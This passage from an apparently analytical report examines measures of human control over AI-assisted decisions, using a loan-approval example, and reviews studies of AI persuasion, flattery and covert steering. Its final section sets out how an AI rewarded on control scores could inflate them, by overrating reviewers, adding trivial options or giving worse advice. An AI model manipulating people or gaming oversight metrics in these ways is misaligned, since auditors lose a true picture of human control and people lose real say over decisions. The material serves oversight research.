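| Steered approval, human model with steering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 bit |
| Standby override | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 bit |
| Trivial options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 bit |
| Informed agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The employee with the inert button has a capability of 0.5 for each goal because the AI happens to produce the outcome she wants half the time. With ζ = 1, the two capabilities add up to 1, so her score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The sum is 1 because exactly one of the two goals comes true on every run. If the list also included "the application is still pending", a goal that the present state already satisfies, she would score 1 bit without having any influence, and the employee at the working gate would score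 1.58 bits.

If the employee always presses the button that matches her goal, individual power with ζ = 1 equals log₂(1 + the average causal effect). For a single decision between two outcomes, individual power therefore gives no information beyond the average causal effect unless the human model predicts that she will sometimes act against her goal.

In the informed agreement case, the model has to predict what the competent reviewer would do if she wanted a refusal. She could refuse, so she scores 1 bit. If the model had her follow the file regardless of what she wanted, she would score 0, the same false alarm that the ResQu score gives.

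Under steered approval, suppose the employee wants to refuse a loan and the briefing argues for granting it. She has 1 bit of power if the model predicts that she will refuse anyway, and 0 if it predicts that the briefing will persuade her to grant it. An auditor could get either score for the same office, and would need evidence about how she responds to briefings to choose between them. Even that evidence may not be enough. If the briefing works by changing what she wants, she still scores 1 bit, because the calculation holds her goal fixed and she can always get the outcome that the AI has persuaded her to want.

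## The AI's influence on the person's choice

Several measures have given the same score to steered approval, where the AI decides the loans, and informed agreement, where the employee decides them. In both cases, W, H and O are all 0 on half the runs and all 1 on the other half, and setting H from outside changes O but not W. Any measure calculated only from the log and from interventions on H must therefore give both the same score.

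This covers the average causal effect, the ResQu score, the strength of the arrow from her choice to the outcome, and both kinds of empowerment. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about how her choice responds to the AI.

Intervening on W provides that evidence, and repeating the intervention over many loans measures the AI's influence. Suppose the auditor flips a coin for each file in a sample to decide which outcome the AI will favour, leaving the files unchanged. The employee's choice matches the coin every time under steered approval, but only half the time under informed agreement.

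### Two candidate measures

The simplest measure of this influence is the average effect of the AI's aim on her choice:

P(H=1 | do(W=1)) − P(H=1 | do(W=0))

This is the average causal effect again, one step earlier in the chain. The table puts the two effects side by side.

| Case | Effect of the AI's aim on her choice | Effect of her choice on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Working gate | 0 | 1 |
| Inert button | 0 | 0 |
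| Steered approval | 1 | 1 |
| Standby override | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial options | 0 | 0 |
| Informed agreement | 0 | 1 |

The employee really decides only with the working gate and in informed agreement, the two cases where the AI's influence on her choice is 0 and the effect of her choice is 1. Neither number is enough alone. For example, the employee with the inert button is entirely free of the AI's influence, but her choice has no effect.

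An average can hide the AI's influence on the cases where it matters most. Suppose an employee judges clear files for herself but follows the AI's briefing on the hardest 20%. The AI then decides every hard case, even though its average effect is only 0.2. The auditor should therefore report the effect separately for clear and difficult files.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If half the staff follow the briefing and the other half distrust the AI so much that they always do the opposite, the average effect is 0, even though the AI's aim determines every choice. The capacity of the channel from the AI to the person avoids this problem when the auditor calculates it for each employee separately:

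max over p(w) of I(W; H)

The facts of the case stay fixed, and the auditor sets W from outside. Both kinds of employee then score 1 bit, because an AI that knows how an employee reacts can get her to make either choice.

Capacity is harder to interpret when influence is partial. If an employee grants 70% of borderline loans when the briefing argues for them and 40% when it argues against them, the effect is 30 percentage points, but the capacity is only about 0.07 bits. Most managers would want to know the 30-point difference. Capacity is more useful when the inputs include every briefing the AI could write, because it then measures how far the AI could steer the employee, even if it has never tried.

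### When good advice changes a choice

A good adviser also changes people's choices. Suppose the employee plans to grant a loan, but the AI can see a credit record that she can't, and it truthfully reports that the applicant defaulted twice last year. She then refuses the loan. The report changed her choice, but it would be absurd to count this as a loss of control.

It helps to separate the AI's aim from its briefing, because an auditor can intervene on either.

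| Adviser | Does her choice change if the AI's aim changes? | Does her choice change if the briefing changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for whatever the AI prefers, and she follows it | Yes | Yes |
| Reports the facts whatever the AI prefers, and she follows it | No | Yes |
| Writes anything at all, but she checks the file herself | No | No |

Changing the briefing therefore tests how much the employee relies on the AI, while changing the AI's aim tests whether its preferences affect her decision. If the auditor orders the AI to argue for a refusal, even an honest AI will argue that side, and the result shows only how suggestible the employee is. To test the AI as well, the auditor has to give it a reason to prefer a refusal, such as a reward for refusals, and let it write its own briefing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Shen and colleagues found that agents with hidden incentives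 shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

The result also depends on who knows about the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends causal models to cases where each decision-maker may know about some interventions but not others. An employee who doesn't know that the AI's aim has changed will trust the briefing as much as usual. If the auditor tells her, the experiment measures how well she resists an adviser she has reason to doubt. Both measurements are useful, but the one where she doesn't know is closer to everyday steering.

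Even this test can give a high score to a relationship that serves someone well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) discusses a doctor who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of the patient's understanding of their own health. If the doctor's aims changed, many of the patient's choices would change too. Sharma and colleagues say that this arrangement has the potential to disempower the patient, but that whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. A high score for the AI's aim should likewise be read as a measure of how much depends on the AI's aims being good.

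### Baselines, evidence and endorsement

One way to tell steering from good advice is to compare the person's choice with the one she would have made without the AI. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to do this for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees. These attempts estimate how someone's preferences would have shifted "naturally", without the recommender. But that could mean with random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's system or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the system, so the natural shift isn't necessarily the better one.

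The choice of baseline matters in experiments too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. People in the control group made their decisions using static information cards instead of talking to an AI, so the measured influence excludes some of the effect of simply having information. For the loan office, a baseline without any briefing would count the truthful credit report as influence. It would also miss an AI that left the employee's own mistake uncorrected because the mistake suited its aim.

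Another option is to hold the evidence fixed and vary only the AI's aim, but the result then depends on what counts as evidence. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. If the evidence is everything you have heard, it includes those crashes, and holding it fixed hides the manipulation. If the evidence is the facts of the situation, the test detects the influence, because a speaker with a different aim would have mentioned different facts. An auditor should therefore fix the contents of the loan file and let the briefing vary. This seems the best of the proposals, because it flags a selective report but not an honest one.

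A third proposal is to ask the person whether she approves of the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. This allows for influence that people want, such as when a student asks for help with mathematics. But a platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and the influence may have changed the standards by which a person judges it. An employee who believes a slanted briefing will say that it helped. Her approval would be more informative if she gave it after learning the AI's goal and what it had left out.

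### Incentives to influence people

A designer can also ask, before anyone uses a system, whether its training rewards it for influencing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question with causal influence diagrams, which are causal models with separate kinds of node for the agent's decision D, the utility U that it tries to maximise, and everything else. In the paper's example, a recommender earns utility from clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system can gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

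An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, given what it can observe, every optimal policy satisfies

E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d. Only X takes the value it would have had after d. Everything else that affects U stays as the agent's actual decision left it, apart from the consequences of the change in X.

Suppose the lending AI earns 1 point whenever the employee grants a loan. She grants 50% of loans after a neutral briefing and 90% after a one-sided one, so the optimal policy is to write one-sided briefings, which earn 0.9 points on average. If the AI still wrote one-sided briefings but she chose as she would have after neutral ones, the expected score would fall to 0.5. Because the two scores differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on her choice.

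Designers often don't have these numbers, but they can check the diagram instead. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to U. The recommender's diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose removing this path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the reward.

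The bank could similarly train a model on decisions by employees who read the files without a briefing, and reward the AI for recommending what the model predicts such employees would decide. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading the employee, but it would also gain nothing by pointing out a problem that unbriefed employees usually miss.

Like the other measures, the criterion has difficulty with good advice. If the bank rewards the AI for the quality of the employee's decisions, a path still runs from the briefing through her choice to the reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. And an AI can influence someone without any incentive to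 do so, as a side effect of something else.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as one of four criteria for manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm. Each captures something the others miss, and none is easy to measure.

Intent separates a system that reliably acts on an incentive from one that does so by accident. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They take no position on whether the system has a mind. One test they suggest is to change how a person responds and see whether the system adapts. If the employee stopped reacting to reassuring summaries and the AI switched to alarming ones that pushed her towards the same result, this would be good evidence of intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later defined intention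 within the same kind of causal model. Under that definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues look for this same path from decision to outcome to utility.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But people may be unaware of a system's training, its methods or even its existence, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether they are aware of the influence can also prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as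 covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

Deciding whether an AI's influence is harmful requires judging which changes are good for people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* avoids part of this problem by separately measuring how often the AI uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. The separation is useful because an AI might try to manipulate a reviewer and fail, or steer her effectively using only accurate statements.

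The effect of the AI's aim on a person's choice doesn't measure whether the influence is hidden or harmful. If someone asks an AI to talk her out of smoking, the AI's influence would score high even though she invited it. This is acceptable for a test of control, as long as the auditor treats a high score as a reason to investigate and not as proof of manipulation.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

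Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition concerns what happens to a person rather than what she is able to do, so someone who could have written her own letter to the council is still disempowered if she sends an AI's draft that misstates her views.

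A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. The process had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret.
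3. The larger model wrote a structured summary of the behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
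| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, mild potential was far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it except when the human chose "severe". The first stage also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or with warning signs such as strong dependence on the AI. Actual distortion is probably undercounted, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

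Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through flattery, by endorsing what they already suspected. Users also asked for verdicts and scripts, and often accepted them without changes. Anthropic describes this as people giving up their judgment voluntarily, not Claude pushing them in a particular direction. If that is right, these users are more like the employee who follows any briefing than the victim of an AI with a plan. Different advice from Claude would probably have changed many of their choices, but the study didn't vary the advice, so this is unconfirmed.

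A separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated casts doubt on endorsement as a test. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People seem less able to report an influence the more it has misled them. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed over that period.

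High ratings for such conversations could give an AI the kind of incentive that Everitt and colleagues describe, where its answers affect its reward through the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts how people would rate answers and supplies a reward during training. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so the preference model created no strong incentive to disempower people but did little to discourage it.

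### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can show that an AI causes a change, which transcripts alone can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

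| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics with their colleagues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

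The researchers chose what the AI argued for, but compared it with an AI that didn't discuss the subject, so the effect also reflects anything useful that participants learned. A cleaner test of the AI's aim would have AIs with the same information argue for opposite positions.

Other results suggest that accurate information does not fully explain the persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). These correlations don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but they suggest that it is risky to rely on a reviewer to notice a misleading briefing.

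When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. A bank could similarly limit the length of briefings, but the AI would still have as much influence as a very persuasive human.

The participants were volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, while a loan officer has a file and a professional duty to check it. She may be harder to persuade, but nobody has shown that by running this experiment on loan officers. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading matters for elections, but it offers little protection in an approval system, where the employee decides minutes after reading the briefing and gets a new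 one with the next file.

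## What it takes to compute the measures

Each score for the six cases takes a line or two of arithmetic, because the cases come with their equations. In a real office, somebody has to find the inputs first, and the inputs differ greatly from one measure to another.

| Measure | Inputs |
|---|---|
| ResQu score | A log of the outcomes and of everything the automation measured, inferred and chose |
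| Average causal effect | A randomised trial that sets the person's choice |
| AI's influence on the choice | A randomised trial that sets the AI's aim |
| Degree of responsibility | All the system's equations, and what happened on the run in question |
| Degree of blame | The same, plus a probability for each situation the person thought possible |
| Shapley value | A figure for every coalition |
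| Empowerment | A world model, meaning the probability of each result after each series of actions |
| Individual power | A world model, a human model and a list of goals |

ResQu seems the easiest measure to compute, since a bank may already keep the log it needs, but the calculation fails if the automation records many variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, so a log of 10,000 loans will contain hardly any combination twice. Each combination then seems to predict the decision on its loan perfectly, and the score falls to about 0 even for an employee who decides everything. Using only the AI's final recommendation avoids this problem, but may credit the employee with outcomes that the rest of the automation explains.

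### Trials and single events

A randomised trial does not require a theory of how the system works. If a coin flip sets the employee's choice on each test application, any difference in outcomes beyond chance is caused by the button. The margin of error is at most about 14 percentage points with 100 applications in each group, and about 4 with 1,000.

Trials can easily miss rare exceptions. If an override cancels refusals only for the largest loan in every thousand, a trial with 100 refusals has about a 90% chance of never triggering it. Testing more large loans would help, but only an auditor who already suspects that size matters would think of it.

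Responsibility for a single event is harder to establish, because the bank decides each loan only once and nobody sees what would have happened if the employee had chosen differently. One bank might ignore her choice and grant a random half of loans, while another carries out her choice on a random half and reverses it on the rest. A trial at either bank would find that 50% of loans are granted whatever she presses. But her degree of responsibility is 0 for every loan at the first bank, where her choice changes nothing, and 1 for every loan at the second, where the opposite choice would have changed the outcome. However large the trial, an auditor can't distinguish the two banks without seeing the random numbers.

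The probability of 1/3 that the insecticide caused the neighbour's cold also depends on a choice of equations. Chockler and Halpern assumed that 20% of people catch the cold either way, 10% catch it only if someone sprays, and spraying protects nobody. They acknowledge in a footnote that other models would be reasonable. For example, 20% of people might catch a cold only without spraying, and a different 30% only with it. A trial would still find colds in 20% of people without spraying and 30% with it, but spraying would then have caused every cold among people exposed to it. As with Ted's asbestos exposure, the trial's percentages only narrow the probability to a range, in this case from 1/3 to 1.

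Software makes this easier, because an auditor can rerun a program on the same file with the same random numbers and a different button press. The rerun shows whether the outcome depended on the choice, but it doesn't determine the degree of responsibility. An employee who agrees with the AI has a degree of responsibility of 0 with the inert button and 1 with the standby override, but both give O = W on every rerun, so the auditor has to read the code to discover the override.

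### The cost of exact answers

Even someone who has all the equations must search through the possible contingencies, and 30 yes-or-no side variables have over a billion joint settings. Chockler and Halpern prove how hard this search is in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take an exhaustive search. Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers believe is harder, also covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Condition AC2 has this form because it requires a contingency in which the outcome persists whichever path variables one resets.

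| | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable has two values | FP^NP[log n] | FP∥^NP |
| Variables can have more values | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n] | FP∥^Σ₂ᴾ |

FP means that the rest of the calculation is fast, given instant answers to questions from the class in the superscript. For the degree of responsibility, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the input size, written [log n]. The score can only be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so each answer can halve the remaining range, and a model with 1,000 variables takes about ten questions. Calculating blame means repeating this for every situation the person thought possible. The symbol ∥ means that one can ask all the questions before getting any answers.

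Chockler and Halpern prove that each problem is complete for its class, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. No method can therefore be fast on every model unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. These results describe the worst case under the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. A computer can search an approval system with a dozen yes-or-no variables by brute force, but probably not a detailed model of the AI's internal workings.

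Computing the Shapley value exactly for n parties requires a figure for each of 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten parties and over a billion for thirty. Sampling avoids most of this work. The auditor puts the parties in a random order, records what each one adds when it joins, and averages over many such orders. If every contribution is between 0 and 1, 10,000 orders give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many parties there are. But measuring each contribution requires running or simulating the system with some parties missing.

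Individual power is quick to calculate for one goal. But any set of states can be a goal, and 20 states form over a million possible sets, so in practice the auditor has to choose a short list of goals.

### Calculating channel capacity

The standard way to calculate empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the probability distribution over actions that transmits the most information. It requires the probability p(s | a) of each result s after each action a.

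1. Give every action the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how often each result occurs overall, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. Score each action by how far its results differ from that overall pattern, D(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2^D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the numbers settle.

In each round, the average of D(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current pattern. The capacity lies between this average and the largest D(a), so the calculation can stop once these two values are close enough. The table shows the rounds for the software that carries out every approval but ignores half of the refusals.

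| Round | Share of refusals | D for approving | D for refusing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 46% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| Final | 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

Computing empowerment is trivial for two buttons, but with a fixed plan of several actions, every possible sequence counts as a separate input. Ten actions over ten steps make 10 billion sequences. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) gives the number of operations as about NᴷS² for N actions, K steps and S states. Five actions, five steps and 400 states require around 500 million operations. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

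The number of action sequences matters much less in the closed-loop version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, where the person sees the full state and the measure covers the whole trajectory. One can start at the last step, find the best mix of actions in each state, and work backwards, adding the expected value of the next state each time. Each of these smaller problems has ten inputs instead of 10 billion. The shortcut doesn't reduce the number of states, and it fails when the person can't see something important, such as whether the bank's software is currently reversing her decisions.

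Other shortcuts for physical machines rely on linear dynamics or Gaussian distributions, neither of which describes yes-or-no approvals. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, derive an efficient calculation for linear systems with Gaussian noise. In their example, the capacity levels off as the horizon grows, because the effects of old control signals gradually fade. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replace the enumeration with Gaussian approximations, but test this only on a simulated pendulum.

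### Estimates from examples

Mohamed and Rezende avoid the enumeration by training a neural network to guess. The network sees the starting state s and the final state s′, and gives a probability q to each sequence of actions a that could have led from one to the other. For any such q,

I(A; S′) ≥ Ent(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

This is a variational lower bound. It equals the true mutual information if the guesses have the right probabilities and is lower otherwise. For example, if the bank's software reverses 10% of the employee's decisions and she approves half of the loans, the true value is 0.53 bits. If a guesser sees the outcome and is 90% confident that she chose it, the bound is also 0.53 bits. It drops to 0.32 if the guesser is 99% confident and to 0.36 if the guesser is 70% confident.

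Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in simulated rooms. In one layout, the correlation was 1.00 but R² was 0.90. The estimates apparently ranked the squares almost perfectly but got the amounts somewhat wrong, since R² would be 1 if the values matched. That is accurate enough for a robot looking for the best square, but not for an auditor, who needs the amount. The guarantee also covers only the formula, and their final estimate comes from a second network that approximates the bound, so it can be too high.

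Sampling adds another difficulty. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that, without assumptions about the probabilities, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs exponentially many samples. This is a small problem for a single approval, which carries at most 1 bit, but a large one for an assistant that affects much of a person's life.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses a contrastive method, in which a network learns to tell real examples from false ones. The network gets a description of the current situation and tries to pick out what happened later from a set that also includes events from other runs. It does this with and without being told the agent's action. The more the action helps, the higher the agent's estimated effective empowerment. The method works on ordinary text, where simple counting fails because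 it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states.

| Environment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi | Estimate and directly calculated value | Rank correlation of 0.80–0.94 |
| Three of four website tasks in WebArena | Estimate and reward | Rank correlation of 0.83–0.94 |
| All four WebArena tasks together | Estimate and reward | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
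| Airline customer service in τ-bench | Estimate and reward | Same ranking |
| Retail customer service in τ-bench | Estimate and reward | Reversed ranking |

Only the game experiments test the accuracy of the estimates. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits in the grid puzzle and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the contrastive method. The other rows test whether empowerment predicts success, with only four language models on the websites and three in customer service.

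One model scored well on the Reddit task partly because 40% of its runs left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit. In the retail test, every model failed at least 93% of the time. Small models invented invalid commands and got many different error messages, and that variety counted as influence. A confused person who triggers varied errors would look influential for the same reason.

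These experiments measure the influence of AI agents. To measure people's influence, an auditor would use their actions instead, but an estimate from an ordinary log could be wrong. Suppose the employee's button does nothing, and both she and the AI judge each loan correctly from a credit file that the log omits. Her choices then predict every outcome, so the estimate is near 1 bit although she has no influence. Adding the file to the description of the situation would correct the estimate.

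### Which errors matter

Someone who certifies that people have control needs a lower bound on those people's power, because an overestimate leads the certifier to approve a system that people don't control, while an underestimate leads to an unnecessary investigation. The cautious estimate of the AI's influence on the person's choice is an upper bound.

The contrastive estimate subtracts one lower bound from another, so it is not itself a lower bound. Suppose the current situation and the action together carry 3.0 bits about the future, and the situation alone carries 2.6, so the action contributes 0.4. If the network's estimates are 2.9 and 2.2, the difference is 0.7. Errors can also make the estimate negative, which true mutual information never is. In a test where an agent had to find a password and log in, the estimate averaged −0.094 bits for invalid attempts and 0.268 for valid ones.

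Exact formulas can also give inflated scores when the probabilities come from a small sample. Suppose eight buttons have no effect on which of 50 equally likely outcomes occurs. If the auditor presses each button 250 times, the results will still differ slightly between buttons by chance, and the calculated mutual information will average about 0.12 bits instead of 0. Estimates of individual power will also be too high if the human model makes people too skilful. It is safer to use success rates that real reviewers have achieved.

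### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a lower bound that needs only two averages from a log. The auditor divides the log into windows, and in each window the person pursues one goal from a list of N. Let P be the share of windows in which she achieves the goal she is pursuing. Let K be the average number of goals on the list that come true in a window, whether or not she wanted them. A goal picked at random from the list would then come true at a rate of K/N. Goal revelation, the information that events carry about her goal, is at least

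P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

They call this the satisfaction floor. Suppose there are 8 goals, people succeed 90% of the time, and exactly one goal comes true in each window. Then K/N is 0.125 and the floor is

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.125) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.875) ≈ 2.56 − 0.31 = 2.25 bits

out of a possible 3.

To see why this works, suppose the events of each window are paired with a goal. If the goals are the ones people actually pursued, the events satisfy the goal in 90% of pairs. If the goals are random, they do so in 12.5%. Mutual information measures how much the real pairs differ from the random ones. Recording only whether each goal was satisfied discards information, so the difference that remains can only understate the mutual information.

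A high success rate alone proves little. If four of the eight goals came true in the average window, an auditor could certify only 0.53 bits from the same 90% success rate. The certified amount also depends on the size of the log. With 400 windows, a cautious auditor would use the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for P, about 87%, and certify about 2.1 bits.

The result depends on several assumptions:

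- The person pursues one goal per window, which she holds from the start.
- All the goals on the list are equally likely.
- The log correctly records which goal she pursued and which goals came true.
- The auditor has fixed the list and the length of the windows, and the result applies only to them.
- To count as evidence of influence, her goal must affect events only through her actions.

Real logs will often violate the assumption that goals are equally likely. Suppose a bank grants every loan whatever the employee does, and she wants a grant 97% of the time. Then P is 0.97, K/N is 0.5, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.81 bits of goal revelation, when the true figure is 0. Averaging the success rates for grants (100%) and refusals (0%) with equal weight gives P = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.

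The assumption about her actions can fail even in a perfectly balanced log. If the employee and the AI both want to grant exactly the loans that the file supports, she gets what she wants every time, and the floor is 1 bit even if the button does nothing. Assigning goals at random would reveal a button that does nothing, but it would probably hide any steering by the AI, because an employee told to refuse a loan is likely to refuse it whatever the briefing recommends. The auditor would still have to test the effect of the AI's aim separately.

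The floor can also be positive when people do worse than chance. If exactly one of the eight goals comes true in each window and it is never the one the person wants, the formula gives 0.19 bits. An auditor should therefore check that P is above K/N. Publishing both rates would be clearer, since "90%, against 12.5% by chance" means more to most readers than 2.25 bits.

### The AI or an outside auditor

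An AI system could calculate some of these scores while it works. It has detailed information about each case and some model of the world, and it could compare many hypothetical goals before every action. But it has little evidence about how people would pursue goals they rarely have. For example, a reviewer who approves 97% of proposals provides only 30 refusals in every thousand decisions, although her power depends as much on refusals as on approvals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an AI calculating individual power must model the person's behaviour, and that any guarantee applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

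An outside auditor sees fewer cases, usually after the event, and may not know how the AI will behave in new situations. But the auditor can run trials, read the code that connects the button to the outcome, and ask reviewers what they were trying to achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using individual power when designing a system, because it depends on hypothetical pursuits that no log contains. Once people are using the system, they suggest using the satisfaction floor instead. They advise against training a system on the floor, because that would corrupt the measurement.

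An auditor could check the two calculations against each other by asking the AI to predict how often reviewers will succeed at each goal, then assigning those goals and counting the successes. For the error-prone employee whose software ignores half of the refusals, the success rates would be about 95% for grants and 45% for refusals. An AI that predicted 95% for both would calculate her individual power as 0.93 bits instead of 0.49 (with ζ = 1 and no discounting).

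## How an AI could raise the scores without leaving people in control

An auditor can test an AI's predictions about reviewers and correct those that overrate the reviewers. These errors are harder to remove if the developers reward the AI for a high score, because overrating the reviewers then increases its reward as much as a real improvement in human control would.

A measure of control can serve as a monitor or as an objective. A monitor gives a score to someone outside the system, such as an auditor who tests the reject button every month. If the measure is an objective, the AI works to raise the score because its developers trained it to do so or built it to plan that way. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

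Selection is part of the reason. Suppose a bank tries 100 versions of its approval system and adopts the one with the highest score. The scores differ partly because the versions give people different amounts of control and partly because of unrelated measurement errors. If both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the winner's lead over a typical version will be error. The bank still gets more control than average, but less than the score suggests.

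An AI that plans can do more damage because it can create the error itself. Control over one loan adds at most 1 bit to the score, but an AI can add irrelevant options without limit, so the harder it optimises, the more of the score comes from those options. Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot had a related problem. Its empowerment bonus was too large, so it hovered instead of letting people land.

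### Ways to raise each score

The average causal effect depends on which decisions the auditor tests. If an AI sent the employee a thousand small loans and carried out her choice on every one, her score on those loans would be 1, even if the AI decided the large loans without her.

Routine signatures raise the degree of responsibility. Suppose a manager must sign off on each of a project's 20 steps. She could stop the project by refusing at any step, so each signature has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the project's completion, even if she never reads what she signs.

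The Shapley value can also be high for someone with just as little control. Suppose an AI makes every lending decision, but only after an employee presses "start" each morning. Neither can produce a loan without the other, so each gets half the credit for the year's lending. The employee has no say in who gets a loan, and the vendor could have included the start button specifically to raise the employee's score.

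Worse advice raises the ResQu score, as it did for the weak inspectors in Douer and Meyer's student experiment. An AI rewarded for this score would get more reward by making its recommendations less useful.

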